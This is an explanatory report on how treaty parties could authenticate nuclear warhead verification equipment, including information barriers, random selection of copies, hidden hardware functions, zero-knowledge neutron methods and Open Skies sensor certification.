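The AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma rays) tested joint development between two states that both had warhead secrets. American and Russian specialists wrote the specifications together, and Russian engineers built the machine at Sarov, one of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. It checked three of the attributes used at Los Alamos: the presence of plutonium, its isotope ratio (again below 0.1) and its mass, with the threshold raised to 2 kilograms.

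In the early years the two teams met twice a year and held monthly conference calls. According to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), the Americans knew the plans, the design history and the test results before they saw the machine run. But they did not help build it. The 2012 paper by MacArthur and colleagues therefore says the project explored joint development but did not achieve it.

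It was also slow. Budnikov and colleagues reported in 2005 that fabrication was nearly complete, but the engineers did not assemble the whole system until 2009. Luke calls the timetable much too long and attributes some of the delay to staff turnover, budgets and policy-makers.

The designers helped the monitor mainly by using two computers. The control computer had information about whether the container held something secret and whether the machine was in open or secure mode. The measurement computer handled the physics measurements and could receive no information from the control computer, so it had to treat every object alike in both modes. The Mayak specification had gone further and barred every processor from having information about the mode.

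*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the three-day trial at Sarov in June 2009. The machine was in a secure area, and the American observers sat in a separate conference room with a telephone. In the mornings, Russian operators made the measurements in front of a continuously running video camera. In the afternoons, the Americans watched the recording and asked questions.

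The observers needed some assurance that the video was genuine. Each morning they handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also telephoned requests to smile and wave at the camera. They chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container, which the machine correctly failed. These checks tied the video to the day and to the observers' choices, but they gave no information about what was inside the machine.

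The plutonium sources were better evidence. Russian technicians had made four for the purpose, with certified masses and isotope ratios. The Americans had reviewed data from independent measurements taken before technicians sealed each source in its container, and the operators checked the seals again on camera. One source contained 3.5 kilograms of plutonium with an isotope ratio of 0.07, so it should have passed all three tests. The Los Alamos demonstration had no unclassified object of that kind.

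The operators made seven measurements of test objects, including one of a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time. In five fault tests, which included opening a door in secure mode and cutting the power, the machine shut itself down as designed.

Six of the seven measurements took place in open mode. For the seventh, the operators filled in a groove on a container so that the machine would treat the contents as secret. That container held 1 kilogram of plutonium with a ratio of 0.25, which should have failed on both mass and isotopes. It did, so the machine was not showing green whenever its doors were closed. But nobody measured the 3.5-kilogram source in secure mode, so the observers never saw the machine accept a known good object under real inspection conditions. The account also includes no measurement of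 the fourth source, 2 kilograms at a ratio of 0.10, which was at both thresholds and would have been the hardest to judge. Seven correct results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 35 per cent.

Thron and colleagues say that the demonstration increased the observers' confidence, but that authenticating such a machine will generally not produce absolute confidence. Luke concludes that adversaries can design a measuring system together with a great deal of work, but credits much of the success to how narrow the problem was. Both sides had agreed at the outset on three attributes and on treating all of them as secret. Luke thinks parties cannot jointly design a general-purpose system and should work separately until they know what agreement the equipment is for.

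### A barrier designed by Norway and the United Kingdom

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, the partners also had to avoid revealing any information that might help a state to make one. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe an information barrier that they designed together and built once in each country. A germanium detector measured gamma-ray energies, and an electronic unit showed a green or red light and then deleted the data.

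Its modules allowed a limited kind of selection. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine modules thoroughly for alterations. After the measurement, they could inspect every module except the one that had processed the data.

The partners tried the prototypes in June 2009 in a mock dismantlement of a nuclear bomb, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. They swapped roles, so Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and Britons the inspectors. The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared weapon had gone through the whole process.

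However, the host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, host staff made the measurements, and the players only pretended that authentication and certification had taken place. Norway and the United Kingdom admit that both teams were highly confident despite obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures. They also noticed the two teams becoming friendlier during the week. Since the teams could become this confident without anyone examining the equipment, an inspector's confidence is poor evidence that equipment can be trusted.

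Britain took over as host for a second exercise, held at its Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. The organisers told the host team to put security first and only to react to requests. The Norwegian inspectors could not find out how the containers were made or learn enough about the room where the detector would stand. They therefore could not judge whether the host might fool the detector from outside, which would have been a problem even with a perfectly authenticated detector. They never arrived at a suitable inspection plan.

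Later versions of the barrier measured real plutonium, checking whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. The team tested the barrier in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams, then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. The engineers also wrote versions of the software in Ada, a high-level language, and in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's instructions, to find out which would be easier to authenticate.

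Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) presents the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. It says that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then maintaining the chain of custody, is elaborate and time-consuming, and it claims only that joint design "can help". It also distinguishes trust from confidence, because two states may trust each other yet have little ability to detect cheating. A verification system therefore has to produce confidence whether or not the states are friends.

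Like Luke, the partners doubt that equipment can be settled far ahead of a treaty. They point out that the risks authentication must address depend on the inspection procedures and may change as the parties develop them. This is a serious objection to approving a finished machine early, but a weaker one to agreeing early on a method for examining machines, because the parties could adapt the method once they knew the procedures.

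### Six steps from design to inspection

The most complete method available is MacArthur and colleagues' 2012 proposal. Like the test-ban protocol, it relies on a choice among copies, but here the host supplies them and the monitor chooses.

1. The parties design the machine together and cooperate as far as they can on building and testing it. Each keeps a golden copy.
2. The host certifies several finished copies.
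3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. The parties store the rest under joint seal as spares.
4. The monitor examines its copies at home, using any test it likes.
5. The parties jointly test the chosen copy in the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

Choosing copies at random is one way to settle who has the last private access to the equipment. The host is the last to privately inspect the unit that will measure its secrets, while the monitor privately inspects other units to infer what is inside the one it cannot open. The host must finish its private work before the monitor chooses. Otherwise, the host could alter only the chosen unit, and the monitor would not detect the change by inspecting the others.

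The monitor gains most from the home examination. In its own laboratory, it has time to take a unit apart completely and check whether it matches the documented design. But MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, stress that random selection does not authenticate equipment by itself. It allows the examination to happen at a better time and place, but the monitor must then be able to show that both the unit in use and the units at home have not changed since the selection.

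The fifth step is weaker than it sounds. Testers would normally measure a source without giving its identity to the machine or its designers. Here the sources are kilograms of plutonium in the host's building, and it is hard to see how anyone could load one without the host knowing which it was. The 2012 paper suggests using an electronic generator to imitate the detector's signals, which would test everything except the detectors. The paper reports no known comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow on site.

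Cost is another difficulty, because the host has to build several expensive machines so that the monitor can take some away. MacArthur and colleagues recommend choosing among modules rather than whole machines, using the example of a neutron detector made of six separate slabs. They consider size a greater concern than complexity once the monitor can examine an item at home, because it has time there to study a small, complicated module. However, very small modules are easier to lose track of.

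### The odds of catching an altered unit

Neither paper calculates how much protection the choice provides, but the sum is short. Suppose the host prepares *N* units and secretly alters *k* of them. The monitor picks one to use and *m* to take home, and its examination never misses tampering. The host succeeds if the unit in use is altered and all the units at home are honest. The chance of that is

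(*k*/*N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The first part is the chance that the monitor picks an altered unit for use. The second is the chance that everything it takes home comes from the *N* − *k* honest ones. The chance that the monitor finds tampering at home is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

With ten units, one in use and three at home, the results are:

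| Units altered | Altered unit in use, nothing found | Tampering found | Altered units all among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |

For two altered units, for example, the first figure is 2/10 × 56/84. Altering two units gives a cheating host its best chance of success, but the host is still four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. A state that values its reputation might well find those odds unattractive, unless a single success would be worth the risk.

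Taking more copies home does not help against a single altered unit. If one unit in ten is altered and it is the one in use, the monitor will find nothing even if it takes the other nine home. With one altered unit among *N*, the host's chance of success is always 1/*N*, and only preparing more units reduces it. The risk is higher if the machine needs several identical modules. If it takes six from a batch of ten, a single altered module will end up inside it 60 per cent of the time. Whether one altered module is enough to falsify the result depends on the design.

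The last column of the table matters if the machine breaks down and the parties bring out a spare. The spare may be an altered unit that nobody has examined, so the monitor would be wise to take more copies home to examine before accepting it.

The table assumes that the monitor finishes its examination before anyone relies on the machine. If the inspection happens first, the chance that it uses an altered unit is *k*/*N*, or 10, 20 and 30 per cent for the three rows. The examination may still expose the cheating, but only after the monitor has accepted a false result.

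### Broken custody and missed tampering

All these figures depend on the chain of custody. Under the 2012 procedure, the host guards its certified machines until the inspection. The monitor has to keep track of the chosen unit from the selection onwards, and of the others until they reach its laboratory. If the host can replace the chosen unit without visibly breaking a seal, it will prepare ten unaltered units and make the switch after the monitor has left with three of them. An altered unit then goes into use every time, and the monitor's laboratory never finds anything. The host could also alter all ten and swap the three for unaltered units on their way out of the country.

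Seals therefore have to withstand a government that has time alone with them. In the 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom used seals with glitter on them. The inspectors added the glitter in a random pattern that they could photograph and compare. The comparison worked very well, but some seals began to peel off painted walls, and the team spent a lot of time applying and checking them. The vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. The partners thought the method might be adequate for a short period and wanted new ideas for longer ones.

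Suppose instead that examination is imperfect, and the monitor has only a 50 per cent chance of spotting the tampering in each altered unit it examines, independently of the others. With one altered unit, the host's chance of success stays at 10 per cent, but the monitor's chance of finding the tampering falls from 30 per cent to 15. The host's chance of success rises to 16.7 per cent with two altered units and 20.6 per cent with three. The host now does best by altering five, which succeeds about 23 per cent of the time.

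Assuming that the examinations are independent overstates the monitor's chance of detecting tampering. If the host makes the same alteration to every unit, a technique that misses it in one will probably miss it in all. When the host alters all ten units and each examination has an independent 50% chance of detecting the alteration, the monitor will miss it in all three units one time in eight. But if there is instead an even chance that the monitor's methods cannot detect that kind of alteration at all, the host succeeds half the time, however many units the monitor takes home.

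Random selection makes it risky for a host to treat some copies differently, but it does not protect against a fault that all the copies share unless the monitor can recognise that fault. Such a fault can exist even if both parties act in good faith. If they buy the same processor and the manufacturer has built in a hidden function, that function will be in all ten units and both golden copies, and the intact seals will not reveal it.

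## Handling electronics that cannot be proved free of hidden functions

Somebody has to understand the chip itself to find a hidden function that every copy shares, because running the chip may never reveal it. Suppose a designer has made a processor misbehave only after it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second could need 585 years to reach the right one, and 3,000 ordinary measurements would have almost no chance of hitting it. The trigger could also be a sequence of inputs, each harmless by itself. The search is then far larger because the outcome depends on what the chip has stored, and a single kilobyte of memory can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different patterns, a number with nearly 2,500 digits.

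No agreed list of tests could cover all of that. Engineers can cover a little more of it with fuzz testing, feeding a system large numbers of odd or random inputs. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes this for arms control and tries it on a gamma-ray detector connected to a small Linux computer. Fuzz testing may well catch careless tampering, but it is unlikely to find a trigger that somebody chose to be unguessable.

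### Looking inside the chip

The alternative is to take the chip apart and compare it with its design. For a simple circuit board, an X-ray may be enough. Brotz points out that physical inspection is not enough for programmable parts, because their behaviour depends on the software or settings inside them. The structures in a chip are also around 50 nanometres (50 millionths of a millimetre) in size, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, which is too fine for ordinary X-ray inspection.

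A chip can be altered in ways that even a perfect picture of its wiring would not show. Whether a transistor conducts depends partly on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory implants in the silicon. Researchers have shown that changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix them permanently on or off without changing the wiring or the visible shapes. One such change weakens the circuit that generates random numbers for cryptographic keys. The numbers still pass the standard tests for randomness, but whoever made the change can guess them. Later research found that electron microscopes can reveal some dopant changes. However, the examiner has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it, so the parties can examine samples this way but not the chip they will use.

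Specialists often quote a statement that no accepted method can prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. It is usually credited to a review, but its exact origin is unclear. Kowitt and colleagues cite Yan and Glaser's *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015) for a narrower claim, that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits among millions of tiny transistors. An earlier conference version, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, is milder. It calls hidden trapdoors and information leaks "serious obstacles" to using information barriers, but says that authenticating each component can build confidence. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) is more pessimistic, saying that the absence of backdoors "may never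 be satisfactorily proven".

Modern programmable chips still cannot be proved free of hidden functions. Engineers can prove mathematically that a chip's design meets a specification, but the factory may have made something else. The claim that hidden functions cannot be ruled out is much less persuasive for a circuit whose parts are few and large enough to examine one by one. Proving that nothing is hidden is also a higher standard than the "appropriate" confidence usually expected of monitors. The practical question is whether the parties can replace "nothing hidden" with a narrower requirement that they can test.

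### Processors from the 1970s

One approach is to use a chip that is already thoroughly understood. Kütt and Glaser (2019) take this approach in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. They turned to it after being disappointed by open hardware, meaning equipment whose designers publish the circuit diagrams and software. Their team's first device, built in 2015, ran open-source software on a cheap commercial board, but the processor, the board's circuit and the file that configured its programmable chip were all proprietary.

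Their second device was an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with two add-on cards, whose designs they published. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a transistor-by-transistor replica. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a limited processor leaves little room for a hidden program. They also think it implausible that anyone planted a flaw in the chip in the 1970s to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet designed.

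The device uses a template, which is a measurement of a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts the gamma rays from an inspected object into 12 broad bands of energy and compares the counts with the template's:

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

Here *Mᵢ* is the count measured in a band and *Tᵢ* is the template's count. A large total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt as the genuine object and the same cobalt with a little caesium added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. They set the pass mark arbitrarily at 100 and left the real figure to negotiators. If none of the 150 totals for each object fell on the wrong side of the pass mark, the error rate for each is below about 2 per cent by the 3/*n* rule. At the count rate they expected from a warhead, a measurement would take two or three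 minutes.

The experiment showed that a computer this old can do the job. It was a weak test against cheating, because a state passing off a fake would try to match the whole spectrum.

More importantly, inspectors can check the device more fully. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for both sides to read every instruction. Inspectors can check the processor, a 6502, for hidden functions by comparing it with the published circuit, which is close to an exact comparison with a golden copy. Kütt and Glaser had not yet made that comparison. They suggested using high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or relying instead on evidence of when the chip was made. The date matters because a manufacturer still produces the 6502, so a state could substitute a new, altered one. X-rays of the wiring would probably miss a change in the chip's dopants, as they would in a modern chip. Proof that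 the chip dated from 1983 would be better protection, if anyone could establish it reliably. The add-on cards need the same scrutiny because they include a converter chip and a ready-made power supply.

Template measurements may also need less secrecy than people once assumed. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note that an American system identifies plutonium components from only 16 numbers. They also report that experiments suggest such matching need not reveal classified information. If that is true of real warheads, the host would have less reason to stop the monitor from examining the equipment afterwards.

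### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits the user sets by loading a file. Detector designers like FPGAs because they are fast and adaptable. *FPGA Authentication Methods* addressed how treaty partners could check them. Two years later Brotz, its lead author, applied the stage-by-stage comparison to these chips. The stages are the requirements, the engineers' description of the circuit, the netlist, and finally the loaded file.

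This divides one impossible question into three that inspectors could answer. But many of the tools were still missing, so this was more a plan for inspection than a finished method. Even perfect tools would show only that the file is free of hidden functions. The blank chip itself is a modern integrated circuit with all the problems described above.

One advantage of the blank chip is that its manufacturer doesn't know what circuit the user will load, so it would be hard to build in a fault that falsifies one particular measurement. The 6502's age gives similar protection. But a general-purpose backdoor, such as a secret way to replace the file, would not require knowing how the chip will be used.

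Some designs for AI verification avoid the question of hidden functions by letting each side process the data on a device it trusts. A warhead's owner cannot do this, because the monitor's device would then hold the secret measurement.

### Proving a match without revealing the object

Another approach is to keep the secret out of the electronics. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

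Suppose a host has two closed bags and claims they hold the same number of marbles, but wants to keep the number secret. Out of sight, the host prepares two buckets of marbles so that either bag emptied into either bucket should make 100. The monitor chooses which bag goes with which bucket, then counts. If both totals are 100, the monitor learns that the bags match and nothing more, since an honest host would always produce 100.

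A host whose bags really held 30 and 40 could prepare buckets of 70 and 60, so that each matching pair totaled 100. But half the time the monitor would pair them the wrong way and get 90 and 110. With fresh buckets each time, the host would pass ten rounds less than once in a thousand attempts. The monitor doesn't need to inspect the buckets or know how the host filled them, because it chooses the pairs after the host has finished.

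Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a version of this at Princeton using neutrons. Their detectors have no electronics and contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Neutrons shining through a warhead onto a row of these detectors would produce a secret shadow picture of it in bubbles. The host therefore exposes the detectors beforehand to the opposite pattern. When a genuine warhead adds its own shadow, every detector should end up with the same number of bubbles as if nothing had stood in the way. The random scatter in the counts is also the same as it would be with no object, so it reveals nothing about the warhead.

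The experiment used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood, with seven detectors. Philippe and colleagues added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. Random scatter on that count is about 3 per cent. An object identical to the reference produced the expected flat result. They then tested four altered arrangements. Swapping the pattern left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one all showed up clearly. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a genuine object would produce a difference that large about once in 77 tests. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the pass mark. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such small changes.

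They also worked out a cheating host's chances. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference warhead, and prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference. The monitor assigns the sets at random, so the honest set ends up with the reference one time in ten. Otherwise there is at least one mismatch. If the measurement overlooks a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host escapes with probability

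0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A second independent round would reduce this to under 4 per cent. These odds do not depend on proving that a chip is clean.

### When the match fails

The protection holds only while the objects match. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, reports concerns that a Sandia review panel raised about the original Princeton proposal. If the object is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges appear in the result. If the neutron source stops early, part of the host's prepared pattern remains visible, and if it never starts, the monitor sees the whole pattern. Small errors could also add up over many inspections and reveal information.

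This creates a problem for acceptance tests. The panel expected that any verification system would have to demonstrate that it rejects false items, but with a real warhead's pattern loaded, every successful rejection could leak secrets. The parties can avoid this by running those trials with harmless objects, as Philippe and colleagues did with cubes, but they would still have to argue about how well the error rates measured on cubes apply to warheads. The panel also suggested mixing the counts from all the detectors so that nobody could tell which detector each came from, though it was unsure whether the spread of the counts might still be revealing.

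The panel did like having the monitor choose late, because it thought this could reduce how much authentication the equipment needs, whatever kind of detector the parties use.

Inspections that use fast neutrons have a separate, physical weakness, because fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of a heavy element in much the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, warn that a host might therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to obtain.

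### Hiding the object behind a secret foil

Vavrek and colleagues at MIT dealt with this by using resonances, the particular energies at which each isotope strongly absorbs radiation. In their experiment, a beam of high-energy photons passes through the object and then strikes a foil. Uranium in the object absorbs photons at uranium's resonances, leaving fewer to make the uranium in the foil glow. Thick lead shields the detectors from the object, so they record only the foil. The host chooses the foil and keeps its composition secret, so a monitor who sees a weak signal cannot tell whether the object contains a lot of uranium or the foil contains little. But two identical objects should give the same signal if the foil stays the same.

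Vavrek and colleagues used depleted uranium between plastic sheets as the genuine object and made the fakes by replacing uranium with lead. With all the uranium replaced, the signal differed from the template by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations in three comparisons. With half replaced, it differed by 4.6. A second measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam varied from day to day. An alarm set at three standard deviations would have given the right answer every time, but one genuine comparison is too few to show how often the method would raise false alarms.

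Each object took about an hour to measure, but the objects were thin plates. Vavrek and colleagues calculate that real warheads would take several orders of magnitude longer with the same apparatus. A purpose-built facility costing around $5 million could cut the time to between 15 minutes and five hours, depending on the design.

The method is not zero-knowledge, because the monitor sees a full spectrum. Uranium produces several peaks, and a skilled analyst might combine them to estimate what is in the warhead. The host can add plates of warhead material in undisclosed amounts, so that any such estimate gives only an upper limit.

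Hecla and Danagoulian proposed using slow neutrons instead, with a mask shaped to complement the plutonium core so that the two together look like a flat plate. They tested this only in computer simulations. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, then ran an experiment that replaced the mask with a simpler filter. They used molybdenum and tungsten as stand-ins for two isotopes of plutonium, and the system rejected cylinders with the wrong proportions after about five minutes. A box made to look like the genuine cylinder from the front passed the first measurement but failed when they turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. They acknowledge that a hollow sphere of the right thickness but the wrong radius would pass at every angle, so inspectors would also have to shift the object sideways. They do not claim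 that the system is zero-knowledge either.

### Letting the monitor run the detector

In the Princeton method, the host prepares the detectors in private. Sandia National Laboratories wanted to give the monitor control instead. Sandia's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes CONFIDANTE, a system in which two objects stand on opposite sides of a single neutron detector. A cylinder with a pattern of openings rotates around the detector. The pattern on one half is the inverse of the pattern on the other, so when an opening faces one object, a solid part faces the matching point on the other object. If the objects are identical, the detector counts neutrons at a constant rate, but if they differ, the rate rises and falls as the cylinder turns.

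Nobody has to load secret information beforehand, so in principle the monitor can own the detector and watch the data as they arrive. Sandia tested the system at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide, which cancelled out as expected, while two different objects did not. Sandia's account gives no error rates or measurement times. Vavrek and colleagues add that Sandia had not shown that its approach could detect a fake with a neutron source of similar shape and strength. Poor alignment could reveal an object's outline with this system too, which is why the Sandia team suggested reducing the data to a single number.

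### An information barrier without a chip

The most recent result combines a secret foil with electronics simple enough to inspect. Kowitt and colleagues, from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, built an information barrier that has no software and consists of about 500 separate parts, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors. Inspectors can X-ray each part, test it or cut it open. The detector's raw signal, which could contain secrets, passes through only 15 of the parts.

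The circuit sorts neutrons by arrival time, since slow ones arrive later than fast ones. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of a certain energy, so fewer arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after each pulse. The circuit counts neutrons in that period and in a second one when uranium absorbs few, and blocks everything else. A row of lights shows the count. The ratio of the first count to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

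Highly enriched uranium, used as the genuine item, gave a ratio of 0.372, and depleted uranium, used as the fake, gave 0.482, a difference of six standard deviations. The result comes from two days when the neutron source was steady. Kowitt and colleagues left out a less stable data set in which count rates varied by more than 15 per cent in a day. They have not yet tested plutonium or fakes of the wrong shape.

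They leave negotiators to set the acceptance criterion in advance, which consists of the two counting periods, the measuring time and how large a difference counts as a failure. The drawback of this simplicity is that the circuit must be adjusted by hand to change the counting periods.

Of these responses, this circuit comes closest to making the absence of hidden functions testable, because inspectors could realistically examine every part. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still substitute a doctored part at the factory or during shipping, and they have not worked out how many parts inspectors should destroy or how often they should check again. The 500 parts also do not include the detector, its power supply or the neutron source.

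### What the parties would still have to take on trust

The physical methods help the two sides in different ways. Before it signs anything, a host worried about leaks can experiment in private to find out what anyone could learn from the numbers on display. This is much easier than finding out whether a processor has a hidden transmitter, although the monitor's equipment still has to stay where the host can watch it. The monitor gains most from choosing late, as in the Princeton method, because it can then calculate a cheating host's odds. The MIT experiments used ordinary digital recorders. The foil makes these less dangerous to the host, but the monitor still has to know that they record what the detector measured.

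None of the comparisons shows that an object is a warhead. Marleau and colleagues observe that all the items a host declares could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container. The monitor therefore needs at least one warhead that it has independent reason to believe is real, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. The Princeton and Sandia methods require that warhead to be available at each inspection. This shifts the problem from trusting the chip to maintaining custody of the reference warhead, which seals and guards can at least address.

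For the remaining equipment, Engel and Danagoulian fall back on having the monitor supply *n* copies, from which the host chooses two to leave intact and takes the rest apart. If the monitor has doctored two copies, the chance that both survive is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. Kowitt and colleagues quote the same formula as a limit on the chance of undetected tampering in general. The formula understates the risk if one doctored copy is enough to do harm, because a single doctored copy among ten has a 20 per cent chance of being one of the two left.

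## Deciding who signs: sensor certification under the Open Skies Treaty

Warhead instruments have rarely reached a real inspection, so governments have seldom had to certify one under a treaty in force. They did have to certify aerial cameras under the *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), which let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's whole territory at short notice and take photographs. Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, it entered into force in January 2002, and it eventually had 34 members. From the start, its text limited the cameras, set out how to test them and specified who had to agree with the result.

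The observed state is the host, and the observing state is the monitor. "Certification" has a broader meaning here than in warhead work. It means a joint examination, open to every member, of whether a sensor matches its owner's description and stays within the treaty's limits.

### Limits that protect the state below

Article IV allows four kinds of sensor:

| Sensor | Use | Sharpest ground resolution allowed |
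|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | Detailed daylight photographs | 30 cm |
| Video cameras | A live view of the ground | 30 cm |
| Infrared line scanners | Heat images, by day or night | 50 cm |
| Sideways-looking radar | Images through cloud and darkness | 3 m |

Ground resolution is the shortest distance at which two objects on the ground look separate, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. All four figures limit how sharp the pictures may be, to protect the observed state, and less sharp cameras are allowed. In *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, Spitzer (2018), a physicist who followed the treaty from its beginning, explains that the negotiators wanted observers to be able to identify military vehicles and aircraft but not to study details such as a tank's antenna.

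Every sensor must also be commercially available to all members. This rule stops a rich state from gaining an advantage with secret technology, and in principle lets a worried host buy the same model and study it.

The observed state may insist on supplying the aircraft. It must then normally provide all four kinds of sensor at the best performance allowed, so that the monitor isn't left with a camera that is too poor. The most the monitor's own camera could do is therefore the least the observed state's camera must do, with a little more leeway for radar.

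The treaty's resolution figures meant little until the parties agreed how to measure resolution. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, the members' decision-making body in Vienna, defined a camera's resolution as the width of the narrowest black bar that analysts could pick out in a photograph of a striped target. As Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) point out in *Open Skies*, specialists usually count the bar plus the white gap beside it, so the treaty's 30 centimetres is 60 centimetres by the usual measure. Many participants were disappointed. According to a table reproduced in the book, an analyst can identify a vehicle's model from pictures with 30-centimetre resolution by the usual measure, but only its general type, such as a truck, from 60-centimetre pictures.

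### From documents to a minimum height

Annex D of the *Treaty on Open Skies* sets out the certification procedure. The aircraft's owner gives at least 60 days' notice and names a seven-day period. Any member may send up to four people, though the total is normally limited to 40. At least two weeks beforehand, the owner sends them photographs of each sensor, a description of its parts and instructions for operating it in flight.

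The visitors then have up to three eight-hour periods to examine the aircraft on the ground. The owner must open panels where necessary and hand over its test data showing how resolution changes with height. The visitors may take measurements but may not damage or alter anything. They may keep their notes, which the owner has no right to read.

Next, the aircraft flies over a calibration target in clear daylight. The target is a series of paired black bars on a white background, with each pair narrower than the last. The visitors may inspect the target beforehand. The aircraft makes at least five passes, and the visitors watch technicians develop the film. Analysts then look at the negatives through a magnifier and decide which is the narrowest pair they can still see as two bars.

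From that reading they calculate the lowest height at which the camera may operate. In idealised form, if the aircraft flew at height *H* and the analysts measured a resolution of *L* centimetres, the minimum height is

*H*ₘᵢₙ = *H* × 30/*L*

Suppose the aircraft flew at 1,000 metres and the narrowest bars the analysts could separate were 20 centimetres wide. If that width grows in proportion to height, it will reach 30 centimetres at 1,000 × 30/20 = 1,500 metres, and the camera may not take pictures from any lower. The commission's full formula averages the results from at least five photographs and corrects each one for the contrast between black and white.

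With this method, a camera that is too sharp at 1,000 metres can still be used, but only from higher up. Setting a minimum height leaves much less to argue about than a pass-or-fail result would. Owners sometimes deliberately reduced their cameras' resolution so that the aircraft could fly below the clouds. A panoramic camera shared by ten states had a minimum height of 786 metres with a filter that reduced its resolution, and 3,800 metres without it.

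Reading the bars still takes judgment. On the German target, each pair is about 11 per cent narrower than the one before, and the pair closest to 20 centimetres is 19.8 centimetres wide. In the example above, an analyst who could separate that pair would put the minimum height at 1,512 metres, while one who could separate only the next pair up, at 22.3 centimetres, would put it at 1,347 metres. The procedure therefore uses ten analysts from different countries, discards the highest and lowest readings, and averages the other eight. If a government wanted to keep a rival's aircraft high and told its analyst to claim to see very narrow bars, the procedure would probably discard that reading, but two analysts working together could still shift the average.

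The targets caused a larger problem. At a rehearsal in Germany in August 2001, more than nine years after the signing, a German and a French target gave minimum heights that differed by 20 per cent because their bars had different spacing. That is a difference of 300 metres for a camera with a minimum height of 1,500 metres. Dunay and colleagues recommended agreeing on one type of target. That December, the commission adopted arrangements that allowed a state to name the target it would use, but the differences between targets remained.

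Pilots must also follow air traffic rules, so they cannot always fly at exactly the calculated height. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) gives the method for turning a certified minimum height into a flight altitude. Planners add the height of the highest ground on each leg of the route, correct for temperature and air pressure, and move to the nearest permitted level. The resulting image resolution may differ from 30 centimetres by at most 5 centimetres, so a photograph with 25-centimetre resolution can be legal under a 30-centimetre limit. Because the members had agreed on this tolerance beforehand, nobody could treat a small difference caused by rounding as a violation.

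### Why a light examination was enough

Three days of examining an aircraft would not satisfy anyone authenticating a warhead detector. Nobody at an Open Skies certification compared chips with their designs or searched for hidden switches. The members could accept this because the host received the same pictures as the monitor. Host officials flew on the aircraft, both sides watched the crew seal the film, and each side received the original or a copy. A hidden function would have helped the monitor only if it collected something missing from the shared film. The treaty also banned other equipment for recording electronic signals and required sensor covers that could be removed only from outside the aircraft.

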